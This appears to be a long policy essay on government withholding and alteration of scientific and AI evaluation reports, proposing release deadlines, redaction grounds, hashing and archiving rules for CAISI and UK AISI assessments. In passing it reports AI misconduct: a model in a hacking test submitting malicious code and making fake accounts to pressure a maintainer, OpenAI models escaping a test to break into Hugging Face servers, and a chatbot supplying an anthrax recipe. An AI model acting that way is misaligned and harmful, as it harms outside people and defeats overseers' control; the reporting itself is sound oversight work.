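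The study found that health risks rise with as little as one drink a day. The guidelines of January 2026 advised "less alcohol for better overall health" and gave no number. Robert Vincent, who ran the project until the government laid him off in April 2025, told Scientific American (*Former U.S. health official explains why the Trump administration 'ignored' a key study*) that people at the department had pressed him to "kill this thing". The department denies that it sidelined the research and says it reviewed the study along with other evidence.

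The department had some grounds for preferring other evidence. A separate study that Congress had required from the National Academies linked moderate drinking to lower overall mortality. The withheld study had counted only deaths attributed to alcohol, which its authors say avoids misleading comparisons between drinkers and non-drinkers. *A Biden-era study told Americans to drink less alcohol* (Ungar and Swenson, 2026) reports that the Republican-controlled House oversight committee called the withheld study "fraught with bias" because of its authors' earlier work. Officials writing dietary advice may choose between the two studies, but that choice does not justify keeping the final text of the other from Congress.

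The authors eventually published it themselves in the *Journal of Studies on Alcohol and Drugs* on 9 June 2026, 15 months after submitting it. They could do so because they did not work for the government. The draft had also stayed on SAMHSA's website throughout, so withholding the final version hid much less than the officials might have hoped. Publishing a draft early protected the findings better than the planned report to Congress did.

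### The British ecosystem assessment

In October 2025 the British government was due to publish an assessment of how the collapse of ecosystems abroad would affect national security. The report came from the UK's intelligence chiefs, and officials had planned a launch event in London, according to The Guardian's *National security threatened by climate crisis, UK intelligence chiefs due to warn*. The event did not happen, and The Times reported that the prime minister's office had vetoed publication at the last minute because the report was too negative. A government source did not dispute this when asked, according to BBC News' *Nature loss is a national security risk, intelligence group warns*.

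Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, requested the report under Britain's freedom of information law, and the government published 14 pages on 20 January 2026, about three months late. Three days later, The Times wrote that it had seen a longer internal version, which warned of eco-terrorism in Britain and of tensions between China, India and Pakistan that could lead to nuclear war (Ares, Morter and Bolton, 2026, *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security*). ITV News also saw extracts, including a projection that annual GDP would be 12% lower by 2030 than it would otherwise have been (*Nature loss could cost twice as much as the financial crash*).

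The published version of the UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) judges with high confidence that every critical ecosystem is on a path to collapse. Richard Nugee, a retired general, told MPs in May that the text "does not pull its punches much". He had once written a 120-page report for the Ministry of Defence, which kept it private but published an accurate summary. Sarah Redicker, a social scientist at Exeter, wanted to see the evidence for the stronger claims, and Georgina Chandler of the Zoological Society of London pointed out that nobody can judge a summary without the full text. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records their exchange.

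The committee had asked to read the longer version in confidence. In July ministers replied that they had withheld no information from the committee and would not comment on media reports about internal analysis. The government refused campaigners' request for the full text on security grounds and would not confirm that a longer version existed, according to ZNetwork. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026) reports that the Green Party's leader was still demanding the full text in September 2026. The information request forced the government to release a report, but officials still decided how much of it to publish.

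### The British rules and UK AISI

British departments announce release dates for official statistics in advance, and ministers and officials can usually see the figures no more than 24 hours early. Northern Ireland's Department for Infrastructure publishes a list of the job holders who get this access. For social research, such as surveys and policy evaluations, a civil service protocol allows at most 12 weeks between the agreed final version and publication.

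Departments have followed the protocol less strictly than the rules on statistics. In 2016 Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal judge, led an inquiry for the charity Sense about Science and found that many departments kept no full list of the research they had commissioned, so nobody could say how often they missed the deadline. In 2022 a parliamentary committee had to order the research institute NatCen to hand over a study of disability benefits that the Department for Work and Pensions had refused to publish.

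Neither set of rules covered the ecosystem assessment, because governments do not usually publish intelligence assessments. The rules also do not cover UK AISI's tests, because the tests are neither official statistics nor, for the most part, social research. No public rule appears to set when the institute must publish, so its practice varies from case to case.

The institute can publish very quickly. It and CAISI released their preliminary test of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out. It can also be frank about its own mistakes. In July 2026, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The paper names the model and reports that, when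 testers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

In its own assessment of the incident, published that month, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and noted that the test had run with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off. Readers could compare two accounts, each from an organization with something to be embarrassed about. Outsiders don't know whether either organization saw the other's account before publication.

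The incident had affected somebody outside the institute, so the institute may have had to disclose it. The public does not know which chatbot gave the institute's testers a recipe for anthrax, or which American models beat Kimi K3 at the simulated attack. UK AISI is more open than CAISI about American models, but it still decides for itself what to publish, and a minister could get it to publish less without breaking a rule.

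### A release rule for AI assessments

A workable rule would give CAISI ten days to publish a report after the lead tester signs it as complete, one day more than it took with GLM-5.2. Officials could try to stop the tester from signing, so the rule also needs the legal mandate's deadline of 30 days after the model's public release. If testing is unfinished by then, CAISI would publish the completed parts and mark them preliminary, as it and UK AISI did with Kimi K3.

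Developers also give CAISI access to models before release. Publishing a report then would reveal a product the company has not announced, so the ten days should start on launch day if the report is already complete. For models that are never sold but are used for important work inside the company, the center could publish a summary without product details six months after completing the test.

Only a few reasons should extend the deadline:

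| Reason | What the center may hold back | Longest extension | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The testers find an error in their own work | The affected results | 14 days | The lead tester |
| The report describes a security flaw that the company has not fixed | The description of the flaw | 90 days | The center's director |
| The developer claims a trade secret | The disputed passage | 14 days, while the director decides | The center's director |
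| Any other reason | The whole report | 14 days, once | The commerce secretary in person |

Classified passages need their own rule. For every other delay, the center would publish a notice within two days giving the report's title, its completion date, the reason for the delay and the new deadline. An embarrassing result, an unfinished policy or another agency's wish to be consulted would fall under the last row. The secretary could still delay a report for any of these reasons, but only for two weeks and under his own name. In the PFAS case, a senior official would have had to sign a public reason for the delay in February 2018, and the aide's real reason would have been very embarrassing to publish.

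The report also has to come out even if officials won't cooperate, because the department controls the website. The center should deposit the report with the Government Accountability Office on the day it is finished, and the office would publish it if the deadline passed without a release. An administration would probably claim that this breaches executive confidentiality, so Congress would have to write the arrangement into law. A second office would also hold sensitive drafts. The rule should forbid releases on public holidays and the day after Thanksgiving, and require a week's notice of the release date.

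### What happens when a developer objects

The developer should get the report five days before publication so it can correct facts and mark trade secrets. If it still disagrees with the findings, CAISI would publish on time and print the company's reply beside them. If a trade secret claim is disputed, CAISI would leave out the passage and mark the omission until the director decides. CAISI's own scores would never count as a trade secret.

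Companies must accept the terms of publication before testing begins. If developers could refuse publication after seeing their scores, mostly good results would come out, and the public record would make the industry look better than it is even if no one edited the reports.

The most serious argument against the rule is that developers, who cooperate by choice, might stop sharing their models. Early access can matter more than a public report, because a company that learns of a dangerous weakness early can fix it before launch. If the rule made the center lose access to two or three leading models, it would probably do more harm than good.

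The evidence so far suggests a smaller loss. OpenAI kept cooperating with CAISI after the joint report on its o1 model in 2024, and Anthropic responded to the account of its model's misconduct with its own assessment. But no company has yet faced a rule it could not refuse, or a government report that seriously hurt its sales, so past cooperation is only a rough guide to future cooperation.

Congress could limit the risk that developers refuse testing by applying the rule first to models already on sale, which the center can test without borrowing them. For models that developers lend before launch, the first version of the rule could require only the main scores and the company's reply. The center should also publish a list of large developers that decline testing. Most companies might then find a bad score less embarrassing than being the only one to refuse.

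## Reporting findings that are partly secret

Some findings about AI models are dangerous to publish, and a release deadline doesn't settle what to do with them. A rule for reporting them therefore has to begin with the strongest argument for secrecy.

### The case for secrecy

For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks that had no obviously criminal framing. A bank choosing a model needs to know this, but a criminal could use the same finding to learn how to phrase a request. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2, Z.ai can't fix the copies already in use.

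The argument for keeping details secret is stronger in biology than in software. A software company can usually patch a flaw within weeks of learning about it, and a description of the flaw then does much less harm. Nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen that quickly, so an account of how testers got a working recipe for one from a chatbot could stay dangerous for decades.

Even scores published without further detail reveal sensitive information. Thieves can use them to choose which model to steal. A developer that knows the score at which the government starts to treat a model as dangerous can aim just below it. Test questions that become public soon turn up in the training data of later models, which ruins the test. Companies also want scores for unannounced models kept secret, because competitors could use them to learn what is coming.

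All this supports hiding attack methods, test questions and thresholds much better than it supports hiding conclusions. Once a model is on sale, a determined attacker can learn what it will do by trying it, but a hospital's IT department usually doesn't have time to test it. Secrecy about a released model therefore mostly keeps the findings from people who would have used them for protection.

Companies have also published detailed information about real attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit in a lawsuit over secret AI rules, recounts that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the break-in roughly six weeks later. Two independent groups published an analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents'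 work. OpenAI had invited the two groups and could choose what to leave out of its own report, so the comparison with a government office isn't exact. Still, if a company can publish a reconstruction of an attack, it is hard to argue that a table of scores is too dangerous to publish.

### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced hacking abilities of AI models and sets the threshold for a covered frontier model. The order's testing provisions don't mention biology, and they don't classify the tests that CAISI runs for its own reports.

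The order does not make clear who decides what to share. It tells the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. According to the letter from the Office of Senator Budd, this means the director decides when to share assessments. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, take it to mean that the director decides which models count as covered. Their reading fits the wording better, because the preceding sentence in the order refers to determining a threshold. If they are right, nobody in particular is responsible for sharing, and a tester who wanted permission to publish a score would not know whom to ask.

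The order doesn't require a report to Congress or the public, an unclassified summary, or an end date for the secrecy. The commerce secretary only advises, through the head of NIST, and the order doesn't name CAISI. The reported instruction in June to stop CAISI's public reports therefore went further than the order required.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" either. It adds that NIST's Biden-era agreements to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. The classification is new, and so is the lack of any role for outsiders in checking the results. Theo Bearman, an expert whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, notes that the process has no apparent place for independent evaluators and suggests giving qualified ones access to the models.

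The order also calls for a "voluntary framework" and does not say that it should be classified. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government can choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

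### The framework that stayed private

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline but kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Protect Democracy quotes one official explaining that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

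The next day White House staff went through the framework with selected companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Three sources told Axios that only participants would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Some of the content leaked anyway, including an exemption for lower-cost open models, reported that week in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Semafor reported that officials also told the companies of their plan to hold a public event in August to promote the framework.

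Groups that rarely agree objected to the White House AI framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) describes a letter in which more than two dozen organizations, including the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that secrecy would entrench the largest AI companies and that Congress should see the rules. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed to be building something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

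Companies had some reason to doubt that review was voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, worldwide within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted its controls on 30 June. Protect Democracy says nobody had used that authority on an AI model before. After that directive, companies may well think it unwise to decline a review, although the order rules out mandatory licensing.

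In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) makes the most useful objection. He accepts that the government should hide details that could help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Keeping the framework private could not stop the leading developers from using the criteria to game the tests, because they had already seen it. It did exclude their smaller competitors, independent researchers and allied governments. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

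### Testing FOIA on the framework

Under FOIA, an agency normally has 20 working days to answer a request for records. It must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and if only part of a record is exempt, it must release the rest. Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal basis, but not the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Because new models kept appearing, it sought a quick answer through its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

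The White House science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, releasing 132 pages by 15 September. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) posted images of the first 20, which are mostly gray boxes, and found that almost everything of interest in the full release was redacted. The pages did show that Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

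That day the two sides also filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE (a government clearinghouse for software flaws), the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four agencies. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

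The government did provide an index of the withheld records and the exemptions it was claiming. The table explains them in plain terms.

| Exemption | What it protects | What the government withheld under it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information that the government has properly classified for national security | The seven-page framework, dated 31 July; 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners (46 pages) |
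| 3 | Information that another law requires the government to keep secret, here a 2015 law on sharing cyber threats | The framework; the 28 messages |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | The 28 messages |
| 5 | Internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president | The framework; a seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May |

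The case for withholding the messages is the most convincing. The government said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists, and a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest spies. Withholding the draft order also seems a normal use of Exemption 5, since the draft apparently records discussions with government lawyers. But it was the only record the government offered on the legal authority for the two programs, so the public still doesn't know what that authority is.

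The claims about the framework look weaker. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which falls between the official tests for Secret information ("serious damage") and Top Secret information ("exceptionally grave damage"). Yet in early August an official described the framework as unclassified, and staff discussed it with several companies. The official may have been wrong, or may have meant only part of it. The government can also classify a record after someone requests it, if senior officials approve each case. Under Exemption 3, the 2015 law mainly protects threat information that companies give to the government, and the framework is a government text.

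Exemption 5 is the hardest to judge. A finished policy that officials have shown to outside companies is not an internal draft, but the privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents too. In 2013 a federal judge rejected that privilege for a foreign-aid directive that the Obama administration was withholding, because it was unclassified and officials had distributed it widely. If the AI framework is unclassified, the same reasoning could well apply. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions. A judge could settle much of the argument by reading seven pages in private.

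So far, the lawsuit has done little on the four questions beyond revealing the framework's title, date and length and making the government commit to its reasons in writing. The government took 84 days to refuse the request, which is too slow for a report on a model that competitors may overtake in a month. FOIA can work faster. In 2025, it forced the release of the intelligence memo on Venezuela within weeks.

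If the government withheld a CAISI assessment, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act should not cover CAISI's scores, because it applies to information an agency obtains from someone else, and courts have generally not let agencies use it for their own findings. Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, so it fits a finished report badly, though officials could keep calling the report a draft. Classification would be the government's best defense, because judges rarely overrule officials on national security. The procedure for deciding what to classify therefore matters more than any later request for the report.

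### How intelligence agencies handle the same problem

Intelligence agencies have combined secrecy with public reporting for decades. After the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a law in 2004 that required safeguards for objective analysis. The resulting standards, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, require analysis to be independent of political considerations. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from an earlier judgment.

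The directive also gives words of likelihood a numerical meaning. "Likely" and "probably" mean a 55 to 80% chance, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. On this scale, CAISI's judgment that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release would mean a 55 to 80% chance, which others could dispute. An official who changed "very likely" to "likely" would be lowering the stated probability, which is harder to pass off as a style edit.

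The 2004 law also led to an ombudsman whom analysts can approach about politicization. The ombudsman can counsel them, arbitrate disputes and start inquiries. The ombudsman faced a difficult test when analysts and the director's office disagreed about Russia and China in assessing foreign interference in the 2020 election.

In a report to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 6 January 2021, Barry Zulauf, the ombudsman, described political bias among both managers and analysts. Analysts working on Russia told him that managers had slowed or held back their work because it was unwelcome. Some analysts working on China were reluctant to bring forward their findings because they disliked the Trump administration's policies and did not want to support them. The Russia and China analysts also used different definitions, so similar conduct by the two countries could get different labels.

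The next day John Ratcliffe, Trump's director of national intelligence, cited Zulauf's findings to argue that most analysts had understated China's efforts. The unclassified version of the assessment, published in March 2021 under Biden, kept the majority's view that China had considered trying to change the result and decided against it, and printed a senior analyst's dissent beside it.

Zulauf criticized both managers and analysts, which is about the best evidence of independence an ombudsman can give. But his report came two months after the election, nobody is known to have faced consequences, and he worked in the office of the director whose conduct was in question. The written standards were probably more useful, because they gave him something definite to judge the analysts against. They also provided for the dissent, so readers could see what the experts disagreed about.

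The agencies' annual threat assessment is a closer model for CAISI. In January 2019 the intelligence chiefs publicly contradicted Trump on Iran and North Korea, and he told them to go back to school. In 2020 there was no public hearing or assessment. Congress then required the director of national intelligence to submit the assessment every year in unclassified form, allowing a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. Officials now start with a public document and have to justify what they move out of it, which reverses the usual order.

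The law has kept the assessment in publication, but it doesn't specify which threats to include. In March 2025 the assessment left out climate change for the first time in more than a decade. Tulsi Gabbard, by then the director, told Senator Angus King that she had wanted to focus on the most serious and direct threats and did not recall ordering the omission. Her explanation may be true, but readers couldn't tell whether the analysts had dropped the subject themselves or someone else had removed it.

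### A procedure for AI assessments

CAISI could adapt these practices in four steps. The first two control what becomes secret, and the others preserve a record of it.

1. The testers write the public version at the same time as the secret one. Intelligence analysts already do something similar when they write a "tearline" version of a report, which leaves out the sensitive details so that more people can read it. Both versions must give the same main conclusion with the same degree of confidence. A reader from outside the chain of clearance, with permission to see both, signs a statement that they agree. In the British ecosystem case, MPs could not compare the published text with the longer version that newspapers had seen, so they could not judge whether it was a fair summary. This step would probably add a day or two to each assessment.

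2. Officials may remove material only on grounds listed in advance. For AI, five should be enough: a working attack or an unpatched flaw, steps toward a biological or chemical weapon, test questions that the office will use again, a trade secret supplied by the developer, and intelligence sources. Each gap in the public version shows its ground, its length and the date of the next review. A gap for a software flaw closes when the company fixes it. Possible embarrassment, an unfinished policy and the effect on a company's share price are not on the list.

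The current order on classification, which Obama signed in 2009, already forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. But the officials who apply the rule may be the ones who would be embarrassed. If reports showed where material was withheld and on what grounds, outsiders could at least see patterns, such as officials citing trade secrets only in reports on American models.

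3. On the day of completion, the office gives the full text to congressional committees and an inspector general. The House Science and Senate Commerce committees oversee NIST, and the two intelligence committees have the secure rooms and cleared staff to hold the most sensitive parts. The Government Accountability Office, which would hold the public version for release, could keep a copy as well.

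A secret report is safer when several agencies hold copies. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee sent agencies its full report on the CIA's detention and interrogation program, about 6,700 pages long, and published only a summary. The CIA inspector general's office later destroyed its copy, which the agency said was a mistake. After party control of the Senate changed, the committee's new chairman asked for the copies back, and in 2017 several agencies returned theirs.

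Giving Congress the text doesn't inform the public. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that the Obama administration had secretly interpreted a surveillance law in a way that would anger Americans, but secrecy rules kept them from saying how. The public found out two years later from Edward Snowden's leak. The committees have procedures for releasing secrets, but the House Intelligence Committee used its procedure in 2018 to publish a Republican memo criticizing the FBI, with Trump's approval, so a majority may use this power mainly when it benefits.

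4. On the same day, the office publishes a cryptographic hash of the full text, the same kind of short code that would protect the test plan. It lets the public hold evidence about a document that they are not allowed to read.

### A worked example of the hash

Suppose the secret file for the invented assessment, in which a model solved 26 of 40 hacking tasks, contains only the number 26. The standard hash function SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 digits and letters, and for this file the string begins 5f9c4ab0. The testers publish the whole string. If an official later changes the file to 14, its hash begins 8527a891, and anyone can see that it doesn't match the published one. The hash function can't be run in reverse to recover the file.

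But an outsider could find the secret by guessing. The score must be a whole number from 0 to 40, so there are only 41 possible files. A laptop can hash all of them in far less than a second and find which hash matches the published string. A real report is much longer, but if the office has published everything except one number, an attacker can fill the gap with each possible value in turn and check the hashes the same way.

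The cure is to add a long random value to the file before computing the hash. The testers generate 128 random bits, or 128 coin flips, and keep them with the secret text. An attacker who wants to try every combination of score and random value now faces this many files:

41 × 2¹²⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴⁰

At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take about 440 trillion years. When the office eventually releases the report, it also releases the random value, so anyone can repeat the calculation in a moment.

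Hashing each part of the report separately, with its own random value, is better than hashing the whole file once. Suppose the third part describes a flaw in a browser. Once the company has fixed the flaw, the office can publish that part with its random value, and readers can confirm that it is the original text while the rest stays secret. With a single hash, readers could not check that part unless the office released the whole file.

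The office should also publish the hashes somewhere that officials can't quietly edit. If they appeared only on NIST's website, an official could replace the report and the hash together. The Federal Register, the congressional committees and UK AISI could each hold a copy. UK AISI's staff wouldn't need US security clearance, because a hash with a random value reveals nothing about the text.

### What a hash cannot show

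A hash recorded on a given date can later prove that a file has not changed since then, but it can't show that the findings are true. If an official pressed the testers to soften a sentence on Monday and they computed the hash on Tuesday, the hash would match the softened version. The log of changes therefore has to cover the period before the hash was recorded.

A dishonest office could also prepare two reports, one alarming and one reassuring, publish a hash for each, and later reveal whichever suited it. To prevent this, the office would have to number its assessments, publish one set of hashes per number, and give a reason for every replacement. It also has to keep the exact original file. Even honest staff can change a file without changing a word, by opening it and saving it again, and then it no longer matches the published hash.

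A hash cannot make anyone release a report, and if every copy disappears, nobody can rebuild the text from it. But a published hash makes it much harder to deny that the report exists. The British government would not confirm that a longer version of its ecosystem assessment existed. If the authors had published a numbered hash for each version on the day they finished it, refusing to confirm this would have made no sense, though the government could still have withheld the text.

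## Keeping published reports available and unaltered

A published hash lets readers check whether a report has changed, but officials can still take the report off the web. This usually doesn't violate government records law, because the agency may keep its copy in a file that outsiders never see. US law is fairly strict about preserving records, but it is weak on keeping them public and has very little on changes to their text.

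### What the laws require

The Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to document their decisions and forbids them to destroy records without the approval of the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. Agencies and the Archives agree on how long to keep each kind of record, and only a small share is kept permanently. If officials destroy records unlawfully, the agency's head is supposed to tell the archivist and ask the attorney general to recover them. The president appoints all three of these officials, and Trump dismissed the archivist, Colleen Shogan, in February 2025. Under a 1991 appeals court decision, private groups can sue to make officials start the recovery process, but they can't sue over the destruction itself.

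The Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to give "adequate notice" when it starts, substantially changes or ends a significant information product. It is the only one of the three laws that directly covers rewriting a web page as well as deleting it. But it sets no notice period, so announcing a deletion four days ahead might be enough, and it gives the public no power to object.

The deposit-library law, which dates mostly from 1962, requires agencies to make their publications available to roughly 1,100 libraries through the Government Publishing Office, part of the legislative branch. Certain regional libraries must permanently keep what they receive. A White House official can't edit printed copies held by libraries, so for printed reports this is by far the best protection against changes to the text. The law works poorly for online reports because it covers individual documents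 and many agencies post reports without telling the publishing office. Agencies also decide for themselves which publications are only for official use.

### The removals of 2025

In 2025 the second Trump administration removed a great deal of published material. The results of four of the largest removals differed widely.

| Removed material | Date | What came back | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health pages, mainly at the CDC and the FDA | 31 January | Some pages within 11 days, and 195 sites in all | Court orders |
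| The Agriculture Department's climate pages | Around 31 January | The department promised in May to restore them | A lawsuit, before any ruling |
| NOAA's climate.gov | June | A link to another NOAA page | Former staff rebuilt much of it outside government |
| The website of the climate assessments | Around 1 July | Copies of NCA5 at other addresses | Other federal sites and an outside clone |

The health case began with an order that Trump signed on his first day back in office, telling agencies to use the term "sex" instead of "gender". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, then told agencies to take down websites that promoted "gender ideology". According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), the CDC and the FDA removed pages that doctors used for clinical guidance, drug trials and public health data.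 Public Citizen, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, says the health department gave no advance notice or explanation.

Doctors for America, a physicians' group, sued within days. On 11 February Judge John Bates granted a temporary order covering pages removed "without adequate notice or reasoned explanation", as reported in Fortune's *Judge tells CDC, FDA to restore webpages, data removed*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) gave the agencies until 11:59 that night to restore the pages to their 30 January versions. They complied, but added a notice to restored pages that the administration rejected their content.

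Bates, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, upheld two of the plaintiffs' three claims in his final ruling on 2 July. He found that the government had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to act arbitrarily, by ordering mass removals of material that it had encouraged doctors to rely on. He wrote that the case involved "government officials acting first and thinking later", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies’ Webpages, Data*. He also canceled the OPM memo and the health department's guidance implementing it.

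The ruling required the agencies to restore only pages that were on a list the plaintiffs supplied and that officials had removed or substantially changed because of the two canceled documents, according to Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ First Compliance Report* (2025). The agencies did not have to look for other missing pages. O'Hara, Price and Elsheikh (2025), in *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*, put the list at 222 websites. The government did not appeal, and the two sides agreed on $55,000 for the plaintiffs' legal costs. Doctors for America's *Federal Government Restores Access to Critical Public Health Data* counts 195 websites restored, which is 88% of the list if the two counts use the same unit. According to Office of Personnel Management's *Defendants’ Final Compliance Report* (2025), the agencies did not finish checking the list until around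 the end of 2025, 11 months after the removals.

Bates said the problem was less the policy than the way officials had carried it out. An agency could probably remove a page lawfully if it gave notice, considered who relied on the page and wrote down a sensible reason. The case is therefore a weaker protection than one might expect from the number of restored pages.

On 30 January 2025 the Agriculture Department told its web staff to find and take down pages about climate change. The Northeast Organic Farming Association of New York and two environmental groups sued in February. They argued that the department had failed to give the required notice, acted arbitrarily and withheld records that FOIA requires agencies to post. On 12 May, nine days before a hearing, the government told the court that it would restore the pages, including the interactive tools that the plaintiffs had listed. By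 then farmers had gone through most of the spring planting season without them. The plaintiffs got nearly everything they wanted, but no judge ruled on whether the removal was legal, so later plaintiffs can't cite the case as a precedent.

No court ordered the return of the climate assessments' website. NASA said in July 2025 that it would host the reports, then decided against it, arguing that the program had met its legal duty by giving them to Congress. NASA was probably right, since the 1990 act does not require publication. The U.S. Global Change Research Program's *Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2023) remained on government servers in some form. NOAA's library repository has an entry for it, and a federal toolkit for local planners hosts related files, including the report's appendix on scenarios and the National Academies' *Review of the Draft Fifth National Climate Assessment*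 (2023). But readers had to know where to look, and NOAA's page on the report's peer review lists the closed site as the report's address.

Climate.gov had explained climate science to the public for 15 years. *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression* (Gehrke and Pacenza, 2026) reports that in June 2025 NOAA began redirecting the site's visitors to another page, with a banner citing the Gold Standard Science order. NOAA has not explained which part of the order the site had violated, so nobody has a specific fault to respond to.

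The same article shows why an altered page is harder to detect than a missing one. In November 2025 the CDC kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" on its page about vaccines and autism, but added text beneath it calling that statement "not an evidence-based claim". The page's address did not change, so a program that checks for dead links would not have detected the edit.

### What outside archives saved

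Volunteers and libraries had prepared for the change of government. The End of Term Web Archive, a joint project of the Internet Archive, university libraries and others, copies federal websites around each presidential transition. By early February 2025 it had collected more than 500 terabytes, including over 100 million web pages. Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab copied more than 311,000 datasets listed on data.gov, the government's data catalog, about 16 terabytes in total. The University of California, Santa Barbara, holds a copy of files from the assessments' old site, including *Our Changing Planet*, the U.S. Global Change Research Program's annual report to Congress. Gehrke and Pacenza work for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which compares old and new versions of federal pages and has recorded over 1,000 cases of suppressed information under the second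 Trump administration. The group opposes the administration's policies, but others can check its comparisons against saved copies.

The fullest replacement for a single report is Climate.us's clone of the NCA5 website. *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (Climate.us, 2026) explains that the group put up the clone after the administration took the original offline. The clone keeps the chapters in their original layout, which makes it much more useful than a folder of PDFs.

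An archived copy of a website still leaves out a lot. Archiving software saves what a page shows on the day of the copy, so live data stops updating. It usually can't save the database behind a search box, or a map that fetches new figures each time a reader clicks on a county. The Agriculture Department's tools for assessing climate risk were the hardest part of its website to replace, and only the department could restore them to working order.

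An archived copy also misses later corrections. The U.S. Global Change Research Program's *Fifth National Climate Assessment Errata* (2024) lists changes that the program made in the seven months after publication. One concerns a projection of migration from Mexico to the United States linked to falling crop yields. After someone pointed out an error in the underlying study, the program cut the figures from 1.4 million to 0.7 million people in the intermediate scenario, and from 6.7 million to 3.2 million in the very high scenario. An archive that copied the report in December 2023 and never updated its copy would still show the old figures, which are about twice as large.

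The errata are also a good model for changing a finished report. Nearly every entry gives the date, the reason, and the old and new wording, even when the only change was correcting "morality" to "mortality". The errata include the migration correction even though it made climate change look less harmful.

### The proposal to amend NCA5

On 25 August 2026 the administration tried a different kind of change when the program published a proposed amendment to NCA5 in the *Federal Register* (91 FR 54893), the government's official journal. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had said in 2025 that the administration was reviewing past assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Secretary Wright Lays Bare Administration Plans* called this confirmation of the group's "worst fears".

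The amendment concerns three scenarios with very high emissions: RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and SRES A2. The "8.5" is the extra energy, in watts per square meter, that human influences on the climate would trap by 2100. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, which carries The Hill's story, the notice denies that such scenarios are "plausible policy-relevant baseline futures" and tells agencies not to treat them as expected or business-as-usual conditions. According to Olohan's *White House Ditches Outdated Climate Nightmares For Real-World Policy*, agencies should also attach warnings to findings based on these scenarios and stop using them as the baseline for funding, regulation or infrastructure.

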